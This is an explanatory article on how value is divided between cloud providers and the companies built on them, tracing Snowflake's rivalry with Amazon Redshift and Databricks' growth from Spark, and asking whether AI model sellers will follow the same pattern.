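# How value was divided between cloud providers and the software built on them, and whether AI models will follow the pattern: the cases of Snowflake and Databricks

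## What are the layers of cloud computing, and how can value be divided between them?

In cloud computing, companies called cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and networking over the internet, and customers pay for what they use. The largest providers are Amazon (through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (through Azure) and Google (through Google Cloud). Many other companies run their products on machines rented from a cloud provider. Some of these companies have grown large, including a few that compete directly with their provider's own products. The usual examples are Snowflake and Databricks, which both sell software for storing and analysing a company's data. They often come up in arguments about AI because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for AI models by use, much as Amazon does for servers, and other companies build products on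 those models.

### Renting by the hour

In the early 2000s, a company that wanted to offer a service on the internet had to buy or lease servers before it knew how many users it would have. In August 2006 AWS opened a trial of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out virtual machines, slices of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. AWS offered one type of machine at 10 cents an hour, and a customer could run up to 20 at a time. In the launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, Jeff Barr explained that customers would no longer have to guess how many servers they needed. Buying too many left hardware idle, and buying too few meant that visitors saw a "site too busy" message when traffic surged. One early user wanted to analyse brain scans, which took 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks, and renting 20 machines for two hours cost $4 at the launch price.

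Google began with a more restrictive service. Stocky (2008), in *Google App Engine at Campfire One*, announced a preview of App Engine, which ran web applications on Google's infrastructure if developers wrote them to a fixed structure. Microsoft (2009) priced Azure at 12 cents per machine-hour, and *Windows Azure General Availability* (Microsoft, 2010) announced its full launch in 21 countries on 1 February 2010. Balogh (2013), in *Google Compute Engine is now Generally Available with expanded OS support*, announced the general release of Google's plain virtual machines only in December 2013. By then Amazon's more basic product had set the pattern. *Cloud Programming Simplified* (Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) attributes this mainly to convenience, because early customers wanted the same environment they had on their own computers so that they could move existing software with little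 rewriting. A bare machine also puts few limits on what customers run, so they could use it to run a database that competed with the provider's.

The best-known statement of the economic case for cloud computing is "Above the Clouds: A Berkeley View of Cloud Computing", a report published in February 2009 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Three of the group, Andy Konwinski, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, later helped to found Databricks. Berkeley Lab's *Above the Clouds* (2009), a summary from the same month, quotes the report's core argument that developers with an idea for an internet service no longer need a large sum for hardware. They also no longer lose money by guessing demand wrongly, whether by buying servers that stand idle or by turning away customers they could have served. The group added that renting 1,000 servers for one hour costs no more than renting one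 server for 1,000 hours, so a big job can finish quickly at no extra charge.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Cloud Computing* (Fox, 2011) gives two examples from 2008 of companies renting servers only while they needed them. An engineer at The Washington Post turned 17,481 pages of newly released documents, including Hillary Clinton's schedules as First Lady, into a searchable archive. He used 200 Amazon EC2 machines for less than nine hours, at a cost of under $150. Animoto, a start-up whose software made music videos from users' photos, went from 50 servers to 3,500 in about three days when its application became popular on Facebook, and gave up the extra servers when demand fell.

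In these cases, as Fox pointed out, the risk of misjudging capacity passes to the cloud provider, which has to keep machines ready. A provider can carry that risk more cheaply than its customers could, partly because customers' busy hours fall at different times and partly because of its size. Fox reproduced estimates from 2006 that compare a data centre of about 50,000 servers with one of about 1,000. Storage cost 40 cents per gigabyte a month in the large one and $2.20 in the small one, and one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in the large one and about 140 in the small one. So renting out machines favours a few very large companies with a lot of capital, while the businesses that rent from them can start with almost none.

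*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses venture investment data and a theoretical model to study how the arrival of AWS in 2006 affected start-ups. According to the paper, AWS sharply cut the cost of starting an internet company, and investors responded by putting small sums into more start-ups and abandoning them more readily. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that entrepreneurs were testing more innovative ideas as a result, and that a few long shots were succeeding on a huge scale.

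### From chips to applications

The cloud business has four layers. Chips and data centres are at the bottom. The next layer is infrastructure, the general-purpose machines, storage and networking that other companies rent to run their products. Data platforms are the third layer, and the top layer is applications, software that does a particular job for its user, such as managing sales contacts or writing code. The US standards body NIST has a similar scheme of three "service models": infrastructure, platform and software, each "as a service". The boundaries between the models are loose. Simmon (2018), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, gave buyers worksheets for deciding which model a product belongs to, but acknowledged that the final decision is often partly subjective.

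There is room for a layer between the rented machine and the application partly because the cloud didn't deliver everything it was expected to. Jonas and colleagues reviewed six advantages that the 2009 report had predicted. Four had largely arrived: apparently unlimited machines, no up-front commitment, payment for short periods, and lower costs through scale. The other two, simpler operation and fuller use of the hardware, had fallen short. Customers no longer looked after physical servers, but they had a growing number of virtual ones to manage. Jonas and colleagues listed eight chores this involved, including keeping spare copies in case a machine fails, adding machines as the load rises, and applying security patches. Databases fared badly because they needed machines reserved for long periods even though their work came in bursts. A company can therefore sell a service that handles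 these chores and adds good tools for storing and querying data, which a bare machine doesn't include.

Snowflake and Databricks sell data platforms, which sit between infrastructure and applications. They rent their machines from cloud providers such as AWS, and analysts and engineers use their platforms to build the reports and software that other people see. Snowflake is therefore a customer of AWS, but it is infrastructure to a retailer that builds its sales forecasts on it. Using the two companies as evidence about AI products for lawyers, for example, means extrapolating across at least one layer.

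Cloud providers also expand beyond their own layer. Jonas and colleagues placed Google's BigQuery and Amazon's Athena, which both run queries over large bodies of data, in the same space between the basic cloud and the application. These are first-party products, which the cloud provider sells directly to end customers, alongside or in competition with what its own customers sell. Amazon has expanded downwards too. According to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*, published in August 2026, EC2 has grown from one type of machine to more than 1,200, some of which run on processors that Amazon designed. Many other AWS services run on EC2, including Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to AI models.

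### Foundation models and the token

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use on enormous quantities of text, and often on images and other data. Many different products can be built on the same model, because it can summarise a contract, write a program or answer a customer's complaint. Model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model produces an answer on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and the customer pays by the token. Tokens are the small units in which a model takes in and produces information; in English text, a token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI charges its enterprise customers per million tokens, with one price for input, a much lower one for cached input (material the customer has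 sent before and OpenAI has stored), and a higher one for output.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. Suppose a legal product sends that model a contract of 20,000 uncached tokens and gets back a 2,000-token summary. The contract costs 16 cents and the summary 8 cents, for a total of 24 cents. At OpenAI's enterprise rates, the same numbers of tokens would cost 30 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 0.3 cents with GPT-6 Luna. Real bills diverge further because models differ in how many tokens they use for a task, and a model set to reason at length may use more. Charging by the token resembles charging by the server-hour. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so a company that builds on it may pay for its model and its cloud services on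 the same invoice.

### Four ways to measure a share

The "value" a layer gets can mean any of four quantities. Revenue is what a company's customers pay it. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of delivering the product, which include rented computing for a data platform and model fees for an AI product. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is gross profit minus spending on research, sales and administration. Market value is what investors think the whole company is worth, given the profits they expect from it.

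In a hypothetical example, a customer pays a data platform $100, and the platform pays $25 of that to a cloud provider. The $25 is the platform's only direct cost, though Snowflake's real accounts are more complicated. The cloud provider spends $10 to cover electricity and the wear and replacement of its machines.

| Invented figures | Data platform | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $25 |
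| Direct costs | $25 | $10 |
| Gross profit | $75 | $15 |
| Research, sales, administration | $80 | $7 |
| Operating profit | −$5 | $8 |
| Market value of this business | $600 | $160 |

If a customer pays a data platform $100 and the platform pays its cloud provider $25, the two companies' revenues add up to $125, although the customer spent only $100. The $25 is counted twice. Longer chains make the error worse. If the customer is itself a software company that took $400 from its own users and spent $100 of it on the data platform, the three revenues total $525, although the users spent only $400. Subtracting each company's payments to its suppliers before adding avoids this double counting. In the simple case, the platform keeps $75, the cloud provider keeps $15, and $10 goes to power companies and the makers of servers and chips, for a total of $100.

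The ranking also depends on the measure. The platform is well ahead on revenue and gross profit, but it loses money, and the cloud provider earns the only operating profit in the table. The platform leads again on market value because investors assume, perhaps wrongly, that its spending on engineers and salespeople will pay off.

Operating profit over a long period is probably the best of the four measures of value capture, meaning the part of the value created for users that a company keeps as profit. But it makes a young company that is spending heavily to grow look worse than an older one with the same product. It also leaves out how much capital the owners have tied up. The cloud provider might need $40 worth of buildings and machines to earn its $8, while the platform owns hardly any. The market values of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud can only be estimated, because they are parts of larger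 companies and have no share prices of their own.

First-party products complicate all four measures. If the customer replaces the independent platform with the cloud provider's own equivalent for the same $100, the work still involves a data platform running on rented infrastructure, but one company now collects the whole bill. Amazon publishes a single set of results for AWS that combines rented machines with its own databases, so comparing Snowflake with AWS compares two companies and only roughly compares two layers.

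All of this leaves out the benefit that users keep. If the customer would have paid as much as $300 for the analysis and got it for $100, the customer kept $200 of value, which economists call consumer surplus and which doesn't appear in any supplier's accounts. Competition tends to shift value to customers, so a layer can be extremely useful without being very profitable for any company in it. If a rival forced the platform to do the same work for $60, the industry's revenue would fall by $40 and the customer would be $40 better off. Amazon had lowered EC2's base price from 10 cents an hour to 8.5 cents by the time Fox wrote, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below the previous version.

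Snowflake and Databricks give many founders and investors hope that independent companies can succeed by building on a powerful supplier, even one that sells competing products. Model developers may be becoming general-purpose suppliers like the cloud providers, with other companies paying them and depending on them for their own products. If they do, will others build large independent companies on them?

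## How did Snowflake build a rival to Amazon's data warehouse on Amazon's own machines?

Snowflake's original product is a data warehouse, a database that a company uses for reports and analysis. A shop's tills and website write to other databases, which are designed to record individual sales quickly. The warehouse collects copies of those records, along with data from the accounts and stock systems, so an analyst can find out which products sold best in each region over the past five years. This can mean reading billions of rows, so large warehouses spread the work over many machines.

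### Buying for the busiest day

In 2012 most large companies ran their warehouses on hardware they owned. In a talk, *Snowflake Architecture*, Snowflake co-founder Thierry Cruanes recalled the warehouse of that time as "a big honking machine" in the customer's basement. Teradata had grown rich selling such machines with its own software, and Oracle and IBM competed with it. AWS, which was promoting a cheaper alternative, estimated that a company building and running a good-sized warehouse of its own would spend $19,000 to $25,000 per terabyte per year at list prices. Amazon was also a customer for the older products. Its retail business had a 32-node warehouse (a node is one machine in a group) that cost "several million dollars a year", according to CIO's *Amazon unveils data-warehouse-as-a-service*. *Amazon Redshift and the Case for Simpler Data Warehouses* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues,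 2015) reports that the retail team analysed its web logs on a commercial warehouse of the largest size available, which could process a week of logs per hour and store only 15 months of them.

A buyer had to choose the size of the machine years ahead, even though demand for analysis is very uneven. Vuppalapati, Miron and colleagues (2020) found in *Building An Elastic Query Engine on Disaggregated Storage* that the processing power Snowflake's customers needed could change tenfold within an hour. Buying enough hardware for the busiest hour therefore left much of it idle. The same machine also had to handle different kinds of work. Loading data takes a fast connection and little computation, while a complex query may need the reverse, so the machine suited neither very well.

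### From a flash database to a cloud warehouse

According to Snowflake's own history, Mike Speiser of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures started looking for his next company in 2010. Sutter Hill often develops a business idea itself and then recruits engineers to found the company. Speiser had been the first chief executive of Pure Storage, which sold flash storage devices, and he wanted to build a database designed for flash memory. He spent nearly two years discussing the idea with professors and software architects. In early 2012 he met Benoit Dageville, a senior database architect at Oracle, who told him he was solving "a problem that isn't a problem". Dageville thought a start-up might double the speed at which a database read data, but could gain far more by improving how it processed data. Oracle's customers complained to him that processing was expensive and complex. Over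 several long conversations, the two decided to build a data warehouse in the cloud instead.

Dageville brought in Cruanes, a friend and colleague at Oracle, where both were frustrated. Oracle released a major database upgrade about every four years, and by Dageville's account, in his last year there its engineers spent 90% of their time fixing bugs. He told iTWire's *Why we had to build Snowflake* (2025) that they never took the idea to Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, because a company with a mature database had no reason to pay for a new one. They resigned in August 2012 and set up in a rented apartment in San Mateo, California. Sutter Hill provided $1 million, and Speiser served as interim chief executive. Marcin Zukowski, who had led development of a fast analytical database called Vectorwise in the Netherlands, joined as the third founder.

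Dageville and Cruanes first planned to build their own cloud, and even sketched the hardware, but chose AWS when they realised that the large cloud providers' machines were fast enough. Less than four months after they left Oracle, their supplier became a competitor when Amazon (2012) announced a preview of its own cloud data warehouse, Redshift, on 28 November. The news left them "heartsick", according to Snowflake's history, but they soon decided that Amazon had moved a traditional database into the cloud without redesigning it. They also expected Redshift to persuade companies that a warehouse could run in the cloud, which many doubted.

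Snowflake unveiled its product in October 2014. Clancy (2014), in *Can these Oracle and Microsoft veterans reinvent the data warehouse?*, reported that it had raised $26 million and that Bob Muglia, a former Microsoft executive, had taken over from Speiser in June. She named Redshift as its most direct competitor. Snowflake's first salesman looked for customers by searching LinkedIn for people who listed Redshift among their skills, because their employers probably needed a cloud warehouse.

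The product became generally available in June 2015, and by late 2018 it had attracted more than 1,000 customers, according to BigDATAwire's *Snowflake Rides Cloud Wave to Great Heights* (2019). Frank Slootman replaced Muglia in May 2019, and Snowflake listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2020. A month later a blogger who thought the company's valuation "looked crazy" worked through its main technical paper in search of an explanation. The post's title put the question well: *Does Snowflake have a technical moat worth 60 billion?* (2020)

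### How Snowflake stores data and answers a query

Snowflake's engineers described the system in *The Snowflake Elastic Data Warehouse* (Dageville, Cruanes and colleagues, 2016), a paper they presented at SIGMOD, a leading database conference. Their main decision was to store data in one place and process it in another. The system has three layers.

Snowflake stores all the data in S3, Amazon's file storage service, which many machines can read at once. It splits each table into large files, each holding a batch of rows. Within a file, it groups the values of each column together and compresses them, so a query that needs two columns out of fifty can download just those two. S3 lets a program read part of a file but not change part of one, so to change a row, Snowflake writes a new file and updates the list of files that make up the table.

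**Computing clusters.** Queries run on groups of rented EC2 machines, which Snowflake calls virtual warehouses, though they hold no permanent data. A customer can run several on the same tables, so engineers can load a large batch of data on one cluster without slowing down the finance team's report on another. S3 responds more slowly than a local disk, so each machine keeps copies of recently used data. Vuppalapati and colleagues found that these copies met 60% to 80% of requests, depending on the type of query. A customer can switch off every cluster at night and pay only for storage.

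**Shared services.** The third layer runs all the time and serves all customers. It checks permissions, plans queries and keeps metadata, such as the record of which files belong to which table. It also manages transactions, so that simultaneous changes don't corrupt results. If an analyst adds up the year's sales while an engineer is loading yesterday's, the analyst's query uses the list of files as it stood when the query began, so the total includes either all of the new batch or none of it. Snowflake can keep replaced files for up to 90 days, so a customer can query last week's version of a table or restore one deleted by mistake.

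The metadata also lets Snowflake read much less data. For each file, Snowflake records the lowest and highest value in each column. Suppose a sales table has 1,000 files, each holding one day's sales, and an analyst asks for the sales of 14 March. The service layer compares that date with each file's range and finds the one file that could contain it. The cluster reads only that file and leaves the other 999 in S3. Older databases usually find rows with indexes, which are separate lookup structures that somebody has to choose and maintain. Snowflake collects its ranges automatically, and they take up very little space.

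The method can't skip a file that holds a matching row, though it may read a file that holds none. How many files it skips depends on how the rows are arranged. If each of the 1,000 files contained sales from all three years, every range would include 14 March and the cluster would have to read them all. *Pruning in Snowflake* (Zimmerer, Dam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over a week of work by all of Snowflake's customers in November 2024, the system skipped 99.4% of the files. By then it had more elaborate ways of skipping files than in 2016, including some that work while a query is running.

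The 2016 paper reports only one benchmark and has no speed test against Redshift or any other competitor. The benchmark tests JSON, a format common in web logs, in which records don't all need the same fields. The engineers ran 22 standard queries on 100 gigabytes and on a terabyte of data, both in ordinary tables and as JSON whose structure the system hadn't been given in advance. The JSON queries took about 10% longer, except for two on the terabyte set, which a known bug slowed further. Querying JSON directly at nearly the same speed was useful to companies that had been converting their web data before they could load it.

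### Why speed is nearly free on rented machines

Suppose a company loads its sales data every night, and the job takes eight hours on four machines. That is 32 machine-hours, which cost $64 at a rent of $2 per machine per hour. On 16 machines the job takes two hours, which is still 32 machine-hours, so the company gets its data six hours earlier for the same $64. Now suppose it could own the same machines for $12 each per day, whether they are working or not.

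| Invented figures | 4 machines | 16 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the job | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Cost per night, rented | $64 | $64 |
| Cost per day, owned | $48 | $192 |
| Share of the day an owned machine works | 33% | 8% |

In this example, owning four machines is cheaper than renting them, and the savings would be larger if they were busy all day. But an owner who wants the job done four times as fast has to buy four times as many machines, which then sit idle 22 hours a day.

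The Berkeley group had made the same point about rented servers in 2009, but a warehouse can benefit only if its software can put extra machines to work within minutes and then release them. Dageville told iTWire that he and Cruanes took a long time to see this. Database engineers thought of growth as adding machines to a permanent cluster, and the pair's "aha" moment was realising that they could give one job ten or a hundred times as many machines and then take them away.

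Real jobs don't speed up in exact proportion to the number of machines. In the 2016 paper's example, loading data might take 15 hours on four nodes and two hours on 32. That is 60 node-hours against 64, so the customer pays about 7% more to finish 13 hours sooner. The engineers gave these numbers as an illustration, not a test result. A small query gains much less because it has too little work to split among the nodes.

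Vuppalapati and colleagues studied about 70 million Snowflake queries from two weeks in February 2018 and found that customers resized only about 20% of clusters, some by a factor of up to 100. Average processor use across the system was about 51%, so much of the rented capacity was idle. Still, a customer who never resized a cluster could gain from giving each team its own cluster and switching it off when the team finished work.

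Early customers reported large gains in speed. An executive at Accordant Media, an advertising company that tested the product, told Clancy that answers took five minutes instead of an hour. In a more extreme case from Snowflake's history, an analysis that took about thirty days on a $20 million system finished in six minutes. Extra machines alone could hardly explain a speedup of roughly 7,200 times, and the old system was probably a very poor fit for the job.

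### Why Redshift could not do the same at first

Amazon built Redshift on software licensed from ParAccel, a database company in which it had led an investment round in July 2011, according to The Register's *Actian grabs Amazon Redshift's secret sauce* (2013). The license quickly gave Amazon a working product that it could sell cheaply. *Expanding the Cloud* (2012), on the blog All Things Distributed, listed a starting price of 85 cents an hour for a machine with two terabytes of storage, or $3,723 per terabyte per year. Amazon also advertised a price of under $1,000 per terabyte per year, which required a three-year commitment. Both prices were far below Amazon's estimate for a warehouse that a company built itself.

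ParAccel's software used a design called shared-nothing, in which each machine keeps its own slice of every table on its own disks and processes only that slice. This avoids a lot of traffic between machines and works well as long as the number of machines stays the same.

Changing the number of machines was the hard part. If a Redshift customer wanted to go from four machines to 16 for the nightly load, Redshift set up a new cluster, copied all the data to it, and then retired the old one, as Gupta and colleagues explained. The customer could read the old cluster during the copy but not write to it, so the load had to wait. Going back to four machines required a second copy. With a large warehouse, the copying could easily take more time than the extra machines saved.

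Redshift customers also couldn't stop paying for the processors and leave their data where it was, since both were in the same machines. Gupta and colleagues mentioned that a "meaningful percentage" of customers deleted their clusters every Friday and restored them from a backup in S3 on Monday. Those customers clearly wanted storage without computing enough to rebuild their warehouses every week.

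Muglia, who was selling the competing product, made a broader complaint in a 2015 interview that BigDATAwire later quoted. He said Amazon had hosted ParAccel's software well, but customers still had to do the upkeep. They had to "vacuum" tables, which means reclaiming the space left by deleted rows, and choose distribution keys, the columns that determine which machine stores which rows. Amazon's engineers saw simplicity as Redshift's great strength, and pointed out that most customers had no database administrator and could start a cluster in three minutes. But they agreed that customers still had this work to do. They listed data distribution among the main settings that customers controlled, and left automating table upkeep to future work. Redshift still became the fastest-growing service AWS had launched up to that time.

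Amazon separated Redshift's storage from its computing in December 2019 with a new type of machine called RA3, seven years after it announced Redshift and four and a half years after Snowflake's general release. *Amazon Redshift Re-invented* (Armenatzoglou, Basu and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that looks a lot like Snowflake's. The permanent data is in S3, local disks hold copies of the most used data, and several clusters can read the same tables. Resizing no longer requires copying the whole warehouse. In Amazon's own benchmark, Redshift delivered up to three times the performance per dollar of three unnamed cloud warehouses before tuning, and 1.5 times that of the runner-up after tuning. These results deserve some suspicion because Amazon was testing its own product, but it had clearly closed most of the gap in design.

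By 2016, Microsoft's Azure SQL Data Warehouse also separated storage from computing, as Dageville and colleagues acknowledged. They objected that it allowed only 32 queries at a time and left customers to choose distribution keys. They praised the speed of Google's BigQuery but criticised it for using an unusual version of SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and for being unable to change rows already in a table. Dageville was therefore overstating when he told iTWire in 2025 that Snowflake had an architecture "that no one else has". Snowflake's advantage over Redshift was a lead of several years, which it had to use to win customers before Amazon caught up.

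### What the cloud supplied and what the founders built

Without the cloud, the founders would have had to go into the hardware business or sell software for other people's machines. AWS let a handful of engineers start with $1 million and rent a large cluster only when a customer was paying for it. S3 may have been even more valuable. Before deciding whether to write its own storage system, the team experimented with S3 and found its speed uneven but its reliability "hard to beat". S3 keeps copies of each file in several data centres, and Amazon designed it for 99.999999999% durability, or an average loss of one file in 100 billion per year. Storage was also cheap enough for Snowflake to keep old versions of its customers' data, which would have been expensive on a warehouse's own disks. AWS also had the largest pool of likely customers, many of whom already kept their data there.

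Any other start-up could rent the same machines on similar terms, so these advantages don't explain why Snowflake did better than its competitors. In 2012 most of them were building on Hadoop, free software for processing data on large groups of ordinary computers. More than a dozen systems for running SQL on Hadoop appeared within a short time. Snowflake's founders thought Hadoop was too complicated for most companies, and they spent about three years writing a SQL warehouse that looked conventional but had entirely new internals. The team needed its more than 100 years of combined database experience. The first version of the metadata store, for instance, ran on the free database MySQL, which couldn't scale as far as they wanted. They searched almost in a panic before finding a replacement, FoundationDB, which Cruanes said "saved Snowflake".

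Snowflake's engineers put a lot of work into hiding the rented machines from customers. Snowflake keeps a pool of machines already running, so a customer who asks for a bigger cluster usually doesn't have to wait for Amazon to start one. The engineers replaced the whole system's software every week without interrupting service, by running the old and new versions side by side until the last query on the old one had finished. Customers had nothing to tune. They chose a cluster by T-shirt size, from X-Small to XX-Large, without knowing which Amazon machines they were using or how many.

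The sizes were convenient for customers and also made Snowflake less dependent on Amazon. Because customers bought a size rather than a particular Amazon machine, Snowflake could change the hardware or the price as it liked. It also encrypted customers' data before storing it so that Amazon, its competitor, couldn't read it, although the master keys were in security hardware that Amazon supplied. According to the 2016 paper, Microsoft's or Google's storage service could replace S3. By 2020 Snowflake ran on all three clouds, and Cruanes described customers copying their data from one provider to another so that they could switch if the first one failed.

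## How did Databricks turn an open-source research project into a company on three clouds?

Databricks grew out of Spark, a system for processing data on many machines at once, which the company's founders had already given away. Spark started in 2009 as a research project at the AMPLab, a computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers wanted to fix a weakness in Hadoop, the free software that most of Snowflake's early competitors were building on.

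### Keeping data in memory

Hadoop processed data with a method called MapReduce. To count visits to each page of a website, for example, a "map" step goes through the site's log and notes which page each line refers to, and a "reduce" step adds up the notes for each page. Hadoop spread this work over many machines and wrote the result to disk, with copies on several machines in case one failed. This worked well for a single count, but many machine learning methods go over the same data dozens of times, adjusting a model a little on each pass. Under MapReduce, every pass was a separate job that read the data from disk again.

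Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues (2012) presented their alternative in *Resilient Distributed Datasets*, a paper at the networked-systems conference NSDI. Spark loads the data into the machines' memory once and can keep it there between passes. Memory is much faster than disk, but a machine that fails loses whatever its memory held. Keeping a second copy on another machine would solve that, but it would double the memory needed and create heavy network traffic.

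Spark keeps a record of how it made the data instead of storing a second copy. A resilient distributed dataset, or RDD, is a collection of records that Spark splits among the machines. Programs can't alter an RDD, but they can make a new one by applying an operation, such as a filter, to stored files or an existing RDD. For example, an engineer investigating why a website keeps failing could have Spark pick out the log lines that begin with "ERROR" and hold them in memory for repeated searches. If a machine fails, Spark rereads that machine's piece of the log and filters it again, while the other machines keep what they have. In the paper's tests, this record of steps, called the "lineage", took up less than 10 kilobytes, while a second copy of the data would have taken 100 gigabytes.

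The researchers compared Spark with Hadoop on machines rented from Amazon, each with 15 gigabytes of memory. They ran two machine learning methods for ten passes over 100 gigabytes of data. The methods were logistic regression, which learns to sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, and k-means, which groups similar items. They also tried a version of Hadoop that kept its files in memory.

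| Seconds per pass on 100 machines | Hadoop | Hadoop, files in memory | Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, first pass | 80 | 139 | 46 |
| Logistic regression, later passes | 76 | 62 | 3 |
| K-means, first pass | 115 | 182 | 82 |
| K-means, later passes | 106 | 87 | 33 |

The later passes of logistic regression ran 25 times faster on Spark than on ordinary Hadoop. All ten passes together ran only about ten times faster (73 seconds against 764), because Spark still had to read the data from disk on the first pass. K-means ran less than three times faster overall, because it spends more of its time calculating. Zaharia and colleagues were surprised that Hadoop stayed so slow even with its files in memory. They found that it needed at least 25 seconds to set up and finish a job that did nothing, and that it also lost time converting stored records into a form the program could use.

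In another test they shut down one of 75 machines at the start of the sixth pass of k-means. That pass took 80 seconds instead of the usual 58, and the next one took 58 again. Spark also helped people who weren't training models. Conviva, a video company, cut the running time of a report from 20 hours on a Hadoop cluster to 30 minutes on two Spark machines, partly by loading only the rows and columns it needed. The design suited operations on whole datasets, but the researchers recommended ordinary databases for work that constantly changes individual records.

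### Selling a service around free code

Members of the Spark team, including Ali Ghodsi, Matei Zaharia and Ion Stoica, founded Databricks in 2013. They had noticed that many users struggled to set Spark up, according to *Databricks vs Snowflake* (Harrison and Odum, 2022). Harrison and Odum also write that the founders quit their university jobs, but a 2020 Databricks paper still lists Ghodsi at Berkeley and Zaharia at Stanford.

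Databricks sold a managed service on AWS. It started the machines, installed Spark on them and scheduled the jobs. Customers worked in "notebooks", web pages that combine code with its results. Spark stayed open source, under a license that lets anyone use the code, change it or sell a service based on it.

Free code brought in users whom a new company could never have afforded to reach with salespeople. *LiteMat* (2015) mentions that people by then considered Spark the project with the most committers (programmers with the right to change the code) at the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it. Databricks could look for customers among people who already used Spark, whereas Snowflake's first salesman had to search LinkedIn for people who knew Amazon's product.

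But the same license allowed Amazon to sell Spark without paying Databricks anything. In 2015 Amazon added it to EMR, its managed Hadoop service. Amazon owned the machines and already had the customers, while Databricks had to charge a fee on top of what Amazon charged for the machines. So Databricks needed to offer something that wasn't in the free version.

Part of this was convenience, such as the notebooks and automatic management of clusters. Databricks also ran its own faster edition of Spark, and later added a proprietary query engine called Photon. Harrison and Odum repeat the company's best-case claims that Photon can make work up to 12 times faster and cut costs by up to 80%. Customers pay extra for Photon. For one kind of data pipeline, Microsoft's *Azure Databricks pricing* lists a software charge 2.9 times as high with Photon as without. If the machines cost $1 an hour and the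 ordinary software fee is 50 cents an hour, Photon raises the total from $1.50 to $2.45 an hour, so the customer saves money only if the job finishes in less than about 61% of the time it would take without Photon. A customer can judge Databricks as a whole the same way, by comparing its fee with the cost of running free Spark more slowly and paying engineers to maintain it.

### Delta Lake and the lakehouse

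Many of Databricks' customers kept their data in a data lake, a large collection of files in cheap cloud storage such as Amazon's S3. A lake can hold any kind of data, including images and raw logs, and many programs can read it. But a table in a lake was only a folder of files. If a company was deleting one person's records from 40 files, an analyst who ran a report halfway through would get a mixture of old and new data, and a crash could leave the table corrupted. Finding the files was also slow. S3 lists at most 1,000 per request, so listing millions could take minutes. *Delta Lake* (Armbrust, Das and colleagues, 2020) reports that such storage problems caused around half of the support cases that customers escalated to Databricks between 2014 and 2016.

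Delta Lake, which Databricks offered to customers from 2017, adds a log to each table, a numbered series of small files in the same storage as the data. To delete the person's records, a program writes 40 replacement files and then adds a single log entry that swaps them for the old ones. If the program crashes before it writes the entry, the table stays as it was. As in Snowflake, a report uses the files that were current when it began, so it never mixes old and new data. The log also holds the lowest and highest values in each file, so a query can skip irrelevant files, much as Snowflake does. Armbrust and colleagues report that support cases about cloud storage fell to nearly none after Databricks introduced Delta Lake.

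Snowflake keeps its record of each table's files in its own service, which has to run all the time. Delta Lake keeps both the record and the data in the customer's storage, in formats that other software can read. Armbrust and colleagues argued that Snowflake's approach slows down outside tools, whose requests have to go through Snowflake's service, and can tie customers to one supplier. They work for a competitor, but their point about dependence is sound, because a Databricks customer who leaves still has readable tables in its own account.

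Databricks made Delta Lake open source in 2019, two years after customers first got it. It kept some features for its paid service, including one that automatically rearranges files to speed up queries. Databricks probably had little to lose by then, because similar systems were already free, including Iceberg, started by engineers at Netflix, and Hudi, started by engineers at Uber.

In January 2020 Databricks began promoting the name "lakehouse" for the combination. Its article *What is a data lakehouse* (2020) describes a system that keeps all kinds of data in open formats and supports both machine learning and SQL reports. *Lakehouse* (Armbrust, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) made the academic case. It reported that virtually all Fortune 500 companies had a lake and also copied part of it into a warehouse such as Redshift or Snowflake. These companies paid to store the same data twice, engineers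 had to keep the copies consistent, and the warehouse was often days out of date. Machine learning software worked badly with warehouses because it has to read huge amounts of data with code other than SQL. The paper predicted that the warehouse in its existing form would "wither".

The main doubt about the lakehouse was its speed. A warehouse company can redesign its storage format to speed up queries, whereas a lakehouse has to keep its files in a format that other programs can read. Armbrust and colleagues accepted this restriction and proposed to compensate by keeping frequently used data on fast disks and arranging the records within files more cleverly. Databricks' engine beat leading cloud warehouses in their benchmark, though the seller ran the test, as Amazon did with Redshift. Delta Lake grew to cover half of all computing hours on Databricks within three years, which is better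 evidence that customers liked the design.

### Why Microsoft put its name on the product

Databricks ran only on AWS until late 2017. In November of that year, Microsoft announced Azure Databricks. Databricks (2017) called it a "first party" Microsoft service and said the two companies had worked on it together for a year. Customers could start it with one click in Azure, log in with an existing Microsoft account and find the charges on their usual Azure bill. The Register's *Sparks fly as Databricks buddies up with Microsoft in the cloud* (2017) described this as a much closer relationship than Databricks had with AWS. Databricks sends its own invoices on other clouds, but on Azure, Microsoft sets the price and collects the money, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Azure Databricks Explained*.

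Databricks gained access to Microsoft's corporate customers, many of whom could buy the product under contracts they already had. In the launch announcement, reproduced in Datanami's *Databricks Becomes Microsoft Partner to Offer Its Unified Analytics Platform* (2017), Ghodsi pointed to the large number of Azure customers who wanted this kind of product. Microsoft got a well-known Spark service that its customers were asking for, with help from Spark's creators. It also rented out more machines and connected Databricks to its own products, such as the reporting tool Power BI. Later, Microsoft got some features first. According to its *5 reasons Databricks runs best on Azure*, Azure customers could try the Photon engine before Databricks offered it on any other cloud.

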